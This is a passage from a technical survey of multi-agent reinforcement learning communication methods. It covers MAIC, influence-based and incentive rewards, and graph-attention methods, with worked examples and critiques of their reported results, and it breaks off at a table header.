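L_TD is the usual Q-learning error for the team's value, which a mixing network such as VDN or QMIX computes from the agents' totals. The messages are part of those totals, so the gradient flows back through the channel into the sender's network, as it does in DIAL. The coefficients λₘ and λ꜀ weight the other two losses.

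Lₘ trains the teammate model. Yuan and colleagues want zᵢⱼ to have high mutual information with the action aⱼ that the teammate takes, given what agent i already knows. Mutual information compares two distributions of z, one that takes the teammate's action into account and one that doesn't:

I(zᵢⱼ; aⱼ | τᵢ, dⱼ) = E[log p(zᵢⱼ | τᵢ, aⱼ, dⱼ) − log p(zᵢⱼ | τᵢ, dⱼ)]

The distribution that includes the action is hard to compute, so a second network q approximates it. Replacing the true distribution with an approximation can only lower the average. If z comes from the teammate model, the result is

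I(zᵢⱼ; aⱼ | τᵢ, dⱼ) ≥ −E[KL(p(zᵢⱼ | τᵢ, dⱼ) ‖ q(zᵢⱼ | τᵢ, aⱼ, dⱼ))]

and Lₘ is the sum of these KL divergences over all pairs of agents. Minimising it pulls the teammate model, which doesn't know the action, towards a network that does.

However, this bound guarantees very little. Because a KL divergence is never negative, the right-hand side is at most zero, and mutual information is always at least zero. The inequality therefore holds however poor the teammate model is. Training can even reduce Lₘ to zero by making both networks ignore the action and output the same distribution. If MAIC's teammate models do learn to anticipate actions, it is probably because of L_TD.

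The last loss, L꜀ = −Σ αᵢⱼ log αᵢⱼ, is the entropy of each sender's weights. It is highest when a sender treats all its teammates alike and falls to zero when one teammate gets all the weight. At run time, the team can then drop the message from i to j if

αᵢⱼ < δ / n

where n is the number of agents and δ is a threshold between 0 and 1. With four agents and δ = 0.8, the cut-off is 0.2, so a sender with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 keeps only one link. The rule never silences a sender completely, because the largest of its n − 1 weights is always at least 1/(n − 1). It also ignores the size of the scores. A weight of 0.1 on scores of (−10, +10) has the same effect as a weight of 1 on (−1, +1), but the rule would drop the first message and keep the second.

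### What a sum of scores cannot express

Keeping messages out of the receiver's network limits how the receiver can use them. MAIC could not solve the two-bit game that Foerster and colleagues used to compare RIAL with DIAL. In that game, the sender sees one bit, s₁, and the receiver sees another, s₂. The right action is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ.

Let f(s₂) be the receiver's own preference for action 0 over action 1, and let g(s₁) be the preference that the message adds. To be right when the bits match, the receiver needs both f(0) + g(0) and f(1) + g(1) to be positive. To be right when they differ, it needs both f(0) + g(1) and f(1) + g(0) to be negative. But each pair adds up to the same total, f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1), which can't be both positive and negative.

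A receiver that takes s₁ as an input does not have this problem, because its network can combine the two bits in any way. An MAIC sender can avoid the problem only by inferring s₂ itself, which is one reason the method needs a model of each teammate.

Other protocols are easy to express as a sum of the receiver's own preference and the sender's contribution. In a Hallway task with two agents, the receiver could set its preference for moving to its distance from the goal plus ½, and the sender could subtract its own distance. The receiver would then move only when it was at least as far from the goal as its teammate, which is the rule in the hand-written protocol that solves the task.

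An MAIC receiver's memory also retains nothing of a message except the action it led to. A scout that spots an enemy therefore has to repeat its advice for as long as the advice applies.

### How much MAIC improved coordination

Yuan and colleagues first tested MAIC on level-based foraging. Four agents, each able to see two cells away, had 50 steps to collect two items of food on a 10 × 10 grid. MAIC came close to the maximum return after 800,000 training steps, sooner than QMIX, which doesn't use messages, and the message-based methods NDQ and TMC.

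At one moment, agent 2 gave agent 4 a weight of 1.00, and agent 3 gave it 0.96. Agent 4 could collect a level-5 item with help from any teammate, and it gave most of its own weight to agent 2. Agent 1 was far from the others and had little information about what they were doing, but it still gave agent 2 a weight of 0.94. So a high weight doesn't show that the sender has useful advice, because each sender's weights must add up to 1 and training encourages the sender to concentrate them.

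In a Hallway task with three agents in corridors of lengths 2, 6 and 10, MAIC learned to succeed, while QMIX and TMC almost always failed and NDQ succeeded in only a few runs. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that the task needs efficient communication. But agents can also solve Hallway without communicating, by following a fixed routine, so QMIX's failure partly reflects its training. MAIC also used VDN's simple sum in both foraging and Hallway, so it differed from QMIX in its mixing network as well as in its use of messages.

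The StarCraft comparison was better matched, because MAIC used QMIX's mixing network there. After 2 million training steps on 13 maps, MAIC's average win rate was nearly 20 per cent ahead of the alternatives, and it performed best on up to 10 of the maps. Its lead was large on four of the hardest maps, including some with many units. QPLEX, a method whose agents don't communicate but that combines Q-values more flexibly, learned faster over the first 500,000 steps.

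On two maps, Yuan and colleagues looked for the source of the gain:

- **A larger network without messages.** QMIX with about as many parameters as MAIC did no better than ordinary QMIX, and did worse on one map. Size alone therefore doesn't explain MAIC's advantage.
- **Tailored messages with equal weights.** This version did better than everything except full MAIC.
- **Messages without a teammate model.** Agents that sent every teammate the same message did about as well as QMIX.

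The last result shows that a channel for adding scores isn't enough. But removing the teammate model also removes any benefit it brings to training. Learning to model teammates could improve MAIC's agents even without messages, as learning a language did for Toquebiau and colleagues' agents. The comparison doesn't test this, because it has no team that trains the teammate models but never delivers the messages.

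Later tests by other researchers found less consistent gains. On SMACv2, Bae and colleagues measured win rates of 63.8, 51.9 and 38.6 per cent for MAIC with the three factions. These are only 2 to 4 percentage points above QMIX, less than the spread between QMIX's own runs. TarMAC, whose receivers take messages as an input, won less than half as often as QMIX. That fits the argument that extra input can do harm, but NDQ also feeds messages into the policy and its win rates stayed close to QMIX's.

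*M2I2* reports that MAIC outperformed QMIX by 27.1 percentage points on ordinary StarCraft maps, 10.1 on maps chosen because they require communication, and zero in Hallway with four agents. TarMAC's gains over QMIX were 19.1 points on the ordinary maps and 17.4 on the communication maps. If MAIC's gains came mainly from sharing missing information, they would probably be larger on the communication maps. The pattern may arise because MAIC simply adds its messages to the receiver's action values. An Overseer that sees the enemy but not a distant Baneling can't tell whether the Baneling should go left or right. If it could send the enemy's position, the Baneling could work out the direction itself, but MAIC's messages only score actions.

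### Two explanations for a flat line

Yuan and colleagues also removed messages from trained teams on MMM2, one of the hardest StarCraft maps. They dropped the smallest messages first, except with VBC, which has its own rule for choosing what to drop. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Messages removed | MAIC | TMC | NDQ | VBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 59.8 |
| 10% | 96.2 | 85.0 | 35.0 | 60.0 |
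| 30% | 96.4 | 83.1 | 27.5 | 59.4 |
| 70% | 96.8 | 81.9 | 18.8 | 59.2 |
| 90% | 96.5 | 78.7 | 7.5 | 57.8 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that MAIC can do without most of its messages because most are redundant, which would mean that a few messages provide all the benefit. But the figures would look the same if the trained agents hardly needed messages because their local Q-values were already good enough to win.

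The entropy loss makes these explanations especially hard to tell apart. A team on MMM2 has ten units, so there are 90 possible messages per step. If each unit puts nearly all its weight on one teammate, about ten messages are large and the other 80 are close to zero. Removing 90 per cent of the messages then leaves nine, which is almost every message that could have mattered. Removing the last 10 per cent as well would be the decisive test, but the experiment did not do this. A collapse in the win rate would show that a few messages are essential, whereas a win rate still near 96 per cent would show that the messages were useful mainly during training, or not at all.

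NDQ's collapse without messages is not evidence that they were valuable. An NDQ agent takes messages as an input, so removing them gives its network inputs that never occurred in training. NDQ won 72.5 per cent of battles with all its messages, well below MAIC, even though NDQ relied on messages far more.

### A bonus for influencing others

Some researchers reward agents for affecting what others do, in the hope that coordination will follow. In this approach, introduced by Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agent k's reward is αe + βc. Here e is its reward from the task, c is its influence on the others, and α and β are fixed weights. To calculate c, the agent asks how each teammate j would have acted if k had done something else:

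cₖ = Σⱼ≠ₖ KL( p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ Σₐ′ p(aⱼ | a′, sⱼ) p(a′ | sⱼ) )

The first distribution gives j's action probabilities given k's real action aₖ and what j can see, sⱼ. The second averages these probabilities over all the actions a′ k might have taken. Averaged over many steps, the bonus equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions.

For example, suppose k goes left or right equally often and j copies it 90 per cent of the time. When k goes left, j goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, compared with an average of 0.5 for each, and the bonus is about 0.37. If j ignores k, the bonus is zero. If j does the opposite of k 90 per cent of the time, the bonus is again about 0.37, whether or not this helps any agent.

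Jaques and colleagues tested the bonus on groups of five agents that each had their own reward. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, but an agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby. In both games, an agent can gain by taking apples at the group's expense. The table shows the group's total reward at the end of training. Inequity aversion is an earlier method that penalises an agent when its reward differs too much from the rest of the group's.

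| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Bonus for influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Bonus for influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Bonus based on predicted reactions | 392 | 588 |

Every version did better than agents trained on the task reward alone, but none was best in both games. In one Cleanup run, the bonus led an agent to move only when it was going for an apple. A neighbour that couldn't see the apples could therefore use the agent's movement as a one-bit signal of whether any had grown, without a separate communication channel.

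Jaques and colleagues argue that useless influence should be less of a problem when the bonus applies to messages, because receivers learn their actions from the task reward alone and so will learn to ignore messages that don't help them. In support, agents more influenced by messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But a similar bonus didn't help in Eccles and colleagues' digit game. Receivers may learn to ignore useless symbols without the sender ever learning a useful protocol.

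### When influence helps a team

When a team shares one reward, an agent can earn the bonus by getting in its teammates' way. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a predator that spoils the catch by forcing another predator to change its route. The paper's method, which is unrelated to the message-passing method of the same name, changes the bonus in two ways.

First, the method measures influence over more future steps. A learned model of the environment predicts the next three steps after the agent's real action and after each of 64 alternatives. The influence score c measures how much the teammates' predicted futures differ between the real action and the alternatives. This can reward an agent for making way for a teammate even if the benefit appears only two steps later.

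Second, a gate κ reduces the bonus when the step was bad for the team. It depends on the advantage, which measures how much better the step turned out than expected:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the team's reward and V estimates the future reward from a state. The bonus is 0.05 × κ × c, and κ rises from 0 towards 1 as A increases.

Yu and colleagues compared their method with the original influence bonus and with MADDPG, the learning algorithm to which they added both. Each figure is a team's final return, averaged over five runs.

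| Task | MADDPG | Original bonus | Gated bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey, 5 agents | 34.1 | 42.9 | 57.6 |
| Predator-Prey, 10 agents | 15.3 | 26.8 | 51.2 |
| Cooperative navigation | −24.5 | −23.9 | −18.8 |

The original bonus helped a lot in Predator-Prey but barely helped in navigation, where agents have to spread out over landmarks. Looking ahead mattered more than the gate. In Predator-Prey with five agents, removing the gate lowered the return to 47.3, while limiting the gated method to one step of lookahead lowered it to 41.8. Looking too far ahead also hurt performance, because the model's errors built up. On three StarCraft maps, the average win rate was 88.8 per cent with a three-step horizon and 68.2 per cent with ten steps.

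These agents send no messages, and they receive the bonus only during training. On the StarCraft map corridor, the gated bonus still raised the win rate to 83.4 per cent, from 54.8 per cent with MAPPO, a standard method without messages. If a team with messages beat MAPPO by the same margin, that would not show that it needed the information in them, because silent agents can learn to do as well.

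### Paying another agent to cooperate

Incentive rewards are intended mainly for agents with different interests. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, one agent must pull a lever, which loses it 1 point, so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10. Neither agent gains by pulling the lever itself. If the agent at the door gives the other 2 points for pulling it, both gain.

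Agents have difficulty learning to give reward to a teammate when giving is an extra action trained like any other. Reinforcement learning credits an action for what happens later in the same episode, but a transferred reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later. Within the current episode, the transfer only reduces the giver's own reward.

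Yang and colleagues' method, LIO, instead calculates how a payment will change the recipient's learning. Each agent i has an incentive function with parameters ηᵢ, which takes in the agent's observation and the others' actions and outputs a payment to each of them. Recipient j adds these payments to its task reward, which gives it a return Gⱼ that depends on ηᵢ. It then updates its policy parameters from θⱼ to

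θ̂ⱼ = θⱼ + β Σₜ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ | oⱼ) Gⱼ(ηᵢ)

where β is the learning rate. All the agents play another episode with their updated policies, and the payer measures its own task return Jᵢ. The chain rule then shows how a change in the payments would have affected that return:

∂Jᵢ/∂ηᵢ = Σⱼ (∂θ̂ⱼ/∂ηᵢ)ᵀ × ∂Jᵢ/∂θ̂ⱼ

The first factor is the effect of the rewards on the recipient's learning, and the second is the effect of the recipient's new policy on the giver. LIO also reduces each agent's objective by α times the total reward that agent gives, so that agents don't give rewards unnecessarily.

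A simplified Escape Room shows how this works and where it can fail. Suppose the recipient pulls the lever with probability p, the payer gains 10 when it does, the payment is 2 and β is 1. If p is 0.5, raising the payment by a small amount x increases the payer's next expected return by about 0.6x and its penalty by 0.5αx, so the payment grows if α is below about 1.2. If p is only 0.01, the same raise increases the return by about 0.001x and the penalty by 0.01αx. Unless α is below about 0.1, the payment then shrinks towards zero before the recipient has learned anything. Yang and colleagues describe this as an open problem, and they made their agents keep exploring so that p would not become too small. A penalty on messages can cause a similar failure by teaching agents to stay silent.

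LIO agents came close to the best possible total reward in Escape Room, which is 9 with two players and 8 with three. Agents without payments ended with negative totals, and agents with a "pay" action succeeded only in some runs. In a two-player version of Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other picked nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. Their total reward approached that of a single learner controlling both agents.

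Letting agents give each other rewards doesn't guarantee a fair outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Two LIO agents learned to cooperate. But when Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner that couldn't give rewards, the LIO agent learned to defect and to reward its partner for cooperating. A reward just above 1 is enough, because it lifts the partner's −3 slightly above the −2 it would get by defecting. The two agents' total is then −3 instead of the −4 they would get if both defected, but almost all of the gain goes to the LIO agent.

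### Payments that adjust to the size of the rewards

LIO's incentives can also stop working when the task's rewards change in size. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) replaces learned incentives with a fixed rule, DRIVE. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. Both agents then use the difference to adjust the rewards they learn from.

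In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a defector that gets 0 reports this to its victim, whose average reward is −3. The difference of −3 is added to the defector's reward, making it −3, and subtracted from the victim's, making it 0, so the two swap rewards. Each agent now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. If all rewards double, the difference doubles too, so the rule still works without retuning.

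Altmann and colleagues tested the rule on the Prisoner's Dilemma and three larger games, rescaling or shifting the rewards during training. DRIVE's level of cooperation stayed almost the same under three kinds of change, and dipped briefly before recovering under the fourth. LIO handled the changes in one game, but its cooperation fell significantly in the others. However, DRIVE depends on honest reports, because a neighbour that sends back a false difference could impose an undeserved penalty.

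An outside algorithm can also align agents' interests without payments between them. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) describes one that ranks recorded runs by how well the whole group withstood disruptions, then infers individual rewards that favour the better runs. These rewards reduced the number of collapses, but the method assumes access to the full state and the timing of disruptions.

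### Why payments do less in a team

If the two agents in Escape Room shared one reward, the agent at the lever would have a reason to pull it without an incentive from its teammate. Pulling the lever would earn the team 10 − 1 = 9, and both agents would receive that reward.

The same holds for every team with a single reward. The joint policy with the highest return is best for each member, so no member can gain by deviating from it. Payments can only change which policy the agents find. They can't raise the maximum return, because they don't change what the agents can do or what they know when they act.

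A temporary extra reward can help a team leave a poor joint choice. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the team gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if they differ and 8 if both choose B. A team that has settled on A is stuck, because either agent would lower the reward from 2 to 1 by switching alone. An extra reward of more than 1 for choosing B makes it worthwhile for one agent to switch. The other then gains by following, and the extra reward can stop. But an extra reward of more than 7 for choosing A would draw a team away from the best outcome, because an agent that switched to A alone would get more than 8.

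An incentive message doesn't have this limit, because it can give the receiver information that it lacks when it acts.

### Learned rewards without shared information

Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, tested whether each agent could learn to give itself rewards that help the team learn. Three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. In the decentralised method, DMARL-RSA, each agent trains a small network that computes an extra reward from what that agent sees and does, and agents do not pass rewards to one another. Akella compared this method with IPPO, in which agents learn independently using a hand-written bonus, and with MAPPO, which uses the full state during training.

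| Method | Final reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DMARL-RSA | −24.20 | 0.888 |
| IPPO | −23.19 | 0.960 |
| MAPPO | 1.92 | 0.273 |

The learned rewards did not improve on IPPO. Akella concludes that they can't overcome the basic obstacles to decentralised learning, such as teammates whose behaviour keeps changing and the difficulty of telling which agent earned the team's reward.

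The experiment is too weak to establish a fundamental limit. It covers one task with three training runs per method, and MAPPO had a higher learning rate and more updates than the others. The scores are also hard to interpret. The task's own reward is the negative sum of the distances to the landmarks and any collision penalties, so it can never be positive. MAPPO's score of 1.92 must therefore include some of the hand-written bonus for approaching and covering landmarks, yet MAPPO covered the fewest landmarks of the three methods. Akella attributes this to positioning that reduces the total distance, but agents that are close to the landmarks should also cover more of them.

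The comparison between DMARL-RSA and IPPO is more informative, because both methods learn without central information and used similar settings. In DMARL-RSA, an agent's extra reward depended only on its own observations and actions, so it gave the agent no new information about its teammates. Yu and colleagues' gated bonus uses the full state during training to estimate how an action affects the other agents, and it improved results on a similar navigation task. That extra information would explain why the gated bonus helped and DMARL-RSA's reward didn't, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

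## Graph attention: weighting what neighbours send

A TarMAC agent receives a message from every teammate at every step and only has to decide how much weight to give each one. Robots with short-range radios receive messages only from nearby teammates, and which teammates are nearby changes as the robots move. Many methods therefore treat the team as a graph and process its messages with a graph neural network, which can handle any number of neighbours in any order. These methods use similar equations but differ widely in where the calculation happens, which determines whether a team is really decentralised when it acts.

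### The agent graph and one message-passing layer

An agent graph has a node for each agent and a directed link from j to i if agent j's messages can reach agent i. The links may change at every time step. Agent i's neighbours, Nᵢ, are the agents with a link to i, and often include i itself. Each agent holds a feature vector hᵢ, which at first encodes its observation or memory. In the general form that Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues give, one message-passing layer updates this vector to

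h′ᵢ = ψ(hᵢ, ⊕ⱼ φ(hᵢ, hⱼ))

The function φ computes what neighbour j contributes, ⊕ combines the contributions of all neighbours in Nᵢ, for example by adding or averaging, and ψ computes the new features. CommNet's averaging fits this pattern, with a graph that links every agent to every other.

A graph convolutional network (GCN) weights neighbour j by 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where d is an agent's number of neighbours. For a receiver with four neighbours, a teammate with one neighbour gets a weight of 1/2, and a teammate with nine gets 1/6. These weights depend on the shape of the graph and not on what the agents send, so a scout's urgent warning gets less weight if the scout has many neighbours. Graph attention lets the weights depend on the agents' features instead.

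### How graph attention sets the weights

A graph attention network (GAT) computes an agent's new features in three steps:

1. **Score.** eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU(q · [Whᵢ ‖ Whⱼ])
2. **Softmax.** αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)
3. **Weighted sum.** h′ᵢ = σ(Σⱼ αᵢⱼWhⱼ)

Here W is a learned matrix, q is a learned vector and ‖ joins two vectors end to end. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero, and σ is another nonlinear function.

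Suppose three neighbours have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the neighbours' transformed features Whⱼ are the single numbers 3, 0 and 10, the weighted sum is about 2.9.

This original version of the score has a fault. If q₁ and q₂ are the two halves of q, the expression inside LeakyReLU is

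q₁ · Whᵢ + q₂ · Whⱼ

The first term depends only on the receiver, so it shifts all the neighbours' scores equally. LeakyReLU preserves the order of its inputs, so the second term alone determines the ranking, and every receiver ranks the same neighbours in the same order. A receiver can only change how evenly its weights are spread.

This matters when two agents need different things. Suppose one agent is looking for a red landmark and another for a blue one, and both hear the same two teammates, one near each landmark. With the original score, both agents must give more weight to the same teammate. GATv2, a version from 2021, applies the nonlinear function before q:

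eᵢⱼ = q · LeakyReLU(W[hᵢ ‖ hⱼ])

Code red as +1 and blue as −1, and let x be the colour the receiver wants and y the colour the sender is near. The new score can then represent LeakyReLU(x + y) + LeakyReLU(−x − y). If LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.2, this is 1.6 when the colours match and 0 when they differ, so each agent gives the right teammate a weight of about 0.83. (TarMAC's product of a query and a signature can do the same.)

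### How repeated rounds extend an agent's reach

Suppose agents A, B, C and D stand in a line, each within range only of the agents next to it, and A sees the prey. After one round of messages, B's features contain A's information. In the second round B passes it to C, and in the third C passes it to D. Several rounds within a time step can carry information beyond an agent's direct range, but each round requires another set of messages and further delays the agents' actions.

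Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues point out that an agent can use more layers without more rounds of communication by exchanging messages once and then running several layers on the part of the graph it has heard from. This adds computation but no information from more distant agents. The features the agent computes for a neighbour may also differ from the neighbour's own, since the neighbour hears from agents that the agent doesn't. MAGEC, a method for robot patrols, runs ten layers after a single exchange.

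### Where the attention runs

Researchers call graph attention methods decentralised in different senses. In some methods, attention runs only during training, and agents then act without any messages. In others, a proxy collects data from the whole team at every step, runs attention on it and returns a result to each agent. In others still, each agent computes its own attention weights from the messages its neighbours send.

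| Method | Attention when agents act | Graph | Layers | What the result feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICG | none | complete, weighted by attention | 2 | the critic, in training |
| GA-Comm | on a proxy | sparse, weighted | 1 | each agent's policy |
| MAGIC | on a proxy | sparse, can change each round | 2 or 3 | policy and value function |
| DGN | between neighbours | nearby agents | 2 | each agent's Q-values |
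| HetNet | between neighbours | agents in range, by class | 3 | each agent's policy |

DICG (Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs) uses attention to assign a weight to every pair of agents, then combines the agents' observations with two graph convolutional network (GCN) layers. In the version that Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues describe, only the critic receives the result, and after training the agents act on their own observations alone. If this version outperforms another method, the gain comes from better training, because its agents have no more information when they act than agents that don't communicate.

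GA-Comm, also called G2ANet, first applies hard attention, which keeps or cuts the link between each pair of agents, and then soft attention, which weights the remaining links. Each agent's policy receives the weighted sum of its teammates' features, so the proxy has to keep working at run time. A variant called GAAC uses the same attention only in the critic, so its agents can act without communicating and, unlike in GA-Comm, execution is decentralised.

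In DGN, agents send their features to neighbours, combine what they receive using attention, then send the updated features in a second round. The Q-network receives the results of both rounds, so it can tell direct neighbours' information apart from information that travelled further. HetNet is designed for teams of physically different agents, such as scouts and firefighters. It learns separate attention weights for each combination of sender and receiver class, repeats the exchange at each of its three layers, and limits messages to a fixed number of bits. Its critic uses attention over the whole team, but only during training.

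A proxy needs a perfect connection to every agent, which may be realistic in a warehouse but not for a fleet of drones. DGN and HetNet need only local links. According to Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues' survey, researchers have tested DGN with up to 60 agents, and GA-Comm and MAGIC with up to 20.

### MAGIC: choosing the links, then weighting them

Niu, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Multi-Agent Graph-Attention Communication and Teaming*, extended GA-Comm's combination of hard and soft attention to several rounds. At each time step, their method, MAGIC, does the following:

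1. Each agent encodes its observation and memory as a message.
2. A scheduler applies a graph attention layer to all the messages. For each pair of agents, a small network then outputs gᵢⱼ, which is 1 if agent j should send to agent i and 0 otherwise.
3. A message processor combines the messages along these links, using the weights αᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼ exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ gᵢₖ exp(eᵢₖ).
4. If there is another round, the scheduler can choose a new graph for it, and the processor combines the updated messages.
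5. Each agent's policy receives the final message together with the agent's own memory.

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, cutting the first link changes the weights to 0, 0.73 and 0.27. Because gᵢⱼ appears in the formula for the weights, the gradient reaches the scheduler, which can learn from the task's reward without a separate loss. MAGIC uses the original GAT score, so its receivers rank the neighbours they share in the same order. But the scheduler processes each pair of agents separately, so it can cut a neighbour's link to one receiver while keeping its link to another.

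The scheduler needs information from both agents to decide whether one should send a message to the other, and its attention layer takes every agent's message as input. Every agent must therefore transmit before the proxy can determine which messages to deliver, so a sparse graph reduces what the receivers have to process but not the number of agents that transmit.

Niu and colleagues compared MAGIC with four earlier methods. In their football task, three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper, and the only reward is 1 for a goal. The table gives averages over five training runs.

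| Method | Predator-Prey, 10 predators (steps) | Traffic Junction, up to 20 cars (success) | Football (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 73.1 | 66.7% | 59.2% |
| IC3Net | 55.1 | 85.4% | 70.0% |
| TarMAC with IC3Net's gate | 36.2 | 88.1% | 73.5% |
| GA-Comm | 35.8 | 95.8% | 88.8% |
| MAGIC | 32.9 | 98.0% | 98.2% |

In Traffic Junction, Niu and colleagues linked all the cars and left out the scheduler, so MAGIC's lead comes from how it processes messages. MAGIC beat CommNet by only 0.6 percentage points with at most five cars, but by 31 points with up to 20 cars. That fits the argument that a plain average dilutes each message more as the team grows.

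In football, removing the scheduler lowered MAGIC's success rate from 98.2 to 91.0 per cent, so selecting links seems to help. But each attacker could observe the whole state of the game, so messages weren't needed to fill gaps in its view, though they could still convey memories or intended moves, or make learning easier. The comparison also didn't include a team that played without communicating.

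Niu and colleagues also report that MAGIC communicates 27.4 per cent more efficiently than the baselines on average. They define efficiency as the number of steps that communication saves, divided by the density of the graph, and measured it in a small Predator-Prey task with three predators. MAGIC saved 7.6 steps at a density of 0.644. CommNet, in which every predator always sends to the other two, saved 6.5 steps at a density of 0.667. MAGIC therefore used nearly as many links as CommNet, and was more efficient mostly because it caught the prey sooner. It was only 3 per cent more efficient than GA-Comm, which had a density of 0.514.

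### Estimating the whole state from neighbours

Methods whose agents talk only to neighbours usually still rely on central data or shared networks in training. In DGN, for example, all agents share one Q-network and one set of attention parameters. Shaik, Wang and Smereka (2026) remove this dependence in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*. Their method, DG-MAPPO, gives each agent its own policy, value function and attention network, and each agent learns from its own data and a shared team reward.

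At each time step, agents exchange features with their neighbours for K rounds, using GATv2 scores. The aim is for every agent to end up with an estimate of the global state. Each agent joins this estimate to its own observation and uses both to choose an action and to predict the return. Two further mechanisms keep the agents' attention networks compatible:

- **Parameter averaging.** After a gradient step on its own data, each agent replaces its attention parameters with the average over its neighbourhood, including itself.
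- **A consensus loss.** Training penalises the mean squared difference between an agent's final features and those of its neighbours.

Calling these features an "estimate of the global state" may overstate what they contain, because training never compares them with the true state. The consensus loss rewards only agreement, and agents that all output zeros would agree perfectly. The losses for choosing actions and predicting returns push the features to be useful, but useful features may leave out most of the state.

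Shaik and colleagues tested DG-MAPPO on ten StarCraft maps, with agents exchanging messages within a range of 9. The table shows win rates on four of the harder maps. The other three methods use global information in training, and their agents send no messages at run time.

| Map | MAPPO | HAPPO | MAT-Dec | DG-MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25m (25 Marines) | 100.0% | 95.0% | 86.9% | 95.3% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.4% | 76.2% | 93.8% | 95.0% |
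| MMM2 | 81.8% | 88.8% | 91.2% | 98.9% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.3% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 91.9% |

DG-MAPPO matched or beat the other methods on every map except 25m. Teams can evidently learn to fight well without a central critic, but the comparison doesn't isolate the reason. Unlike the other methods' agents, DG-MAPPO's have messages when they act, and they also learn differently. Shaik and colleagues took the StarCraft baselines' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning those methods. Training a version of DG-MAPPO without messages would have measured the messages' value more clearly.

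The researchers then cut the range to 4 and varied the number of rounds. On 6h_vs_8z, with six agents, the win rate was 77.1 per cent with one round, 83.7 with three and 83.8 with six. On MMM2, with ten agents, it was 90.6 per cent with one round, 92.7 with five and 93.1 with ten. These gains are smaller than or close to the spread between runs. They may be small partly because the graphs were still fairly dense. Each agent had about half as many neighbours as the team had agents, so most information had only a short way to travel.

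The benefit of more communication rounds was clearer in a task with a sparser graph. Six agents each controlled one joint of a simulated running robot and could communicate only with the agents controlling adjacent joints. The agents learned faster with three rounds than with one, and with six they outperformed the centrally trained baselines.

Attention did not always improve on plain averaging. On 6h_vs_8z, it did better for every number of communication rounds tested. On MMM2 and 10m_vs_11m, averaging did equally well when there were at least half as many rounds as agents, and attention helped only with a single round. Perhaps with enough rounds, useful information reaches an agent by several routes, so weighting any one message correctly matters less.

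DG-MAPPO's independence also requires additional communication. With K rounds, the team sends K vectors over every link at each step, and during training the agents exchange network parameters too. Shaik and colleagues acknowledge that central training needs less communication if every agent can reach the centre directly. Their method scales better when agents would have to relay that data across the network. It also assumes that some path connects every pair of agents, and the tests limit communication range but do not include delayed or lost messages.

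### Information-bottleneck graphs for mixed teams

Agents with different jobs may need different kinds of links. A medic has to follow closely what the soldiers beside it are doing, but may need only an occasional report from a unit with another task. Duan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, learn a graph that favours dense links within groups and sparse links between them. They base their method, HIBCG, on the information bottleneck, which looks for a representation Z that minimises

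−I(Y; Z) + β I(D; Z)

D is the input data, Y is the prediction target (here the best joint action), and I is mutual information. Z should therefore contain as much information as possible about the right actions and as little as possible about everything else, with β setting the balance.

HIBCG works in three stages. First, GACG, an earlier method by the same researchers, divides the agents into groups by their recent observations and proposes an initial graph. At each layer, a network then gives every possible link a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a sample from it sets the link's strength. Finally, another network compresses the message each agent receives, and the agent's Q-network takes in the compressed message with the agent's own observation and last action. QMIX combines the agents' Q-values.

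A penalty on each link discourages the network from using it without good reason. It is the KL divergence from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ₀:

½ [ (σ² + μ²) / σ₀² − 1 + log(σ₀² / σ²) ]

On most maps, Duan and colleagues set σ₀ to 0.1 within groups and 0.01 between them. For a link with μ = 0.1 and σ = σ₀, the penalty μ² / 2σ₀² is 0.5 within a group and 50 between groups. A link between groups must therefore improve the team's predictions far more than a link within a group to be worth keeping.

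Duan and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on MMM2, which has three unit types, and on a 36-agent MAgent task, a simulated battle between large groups. The table gives averages and standard deviations over at least five runs.

| Version | MMM2 win rate | MAgent return |
|---|---|---|
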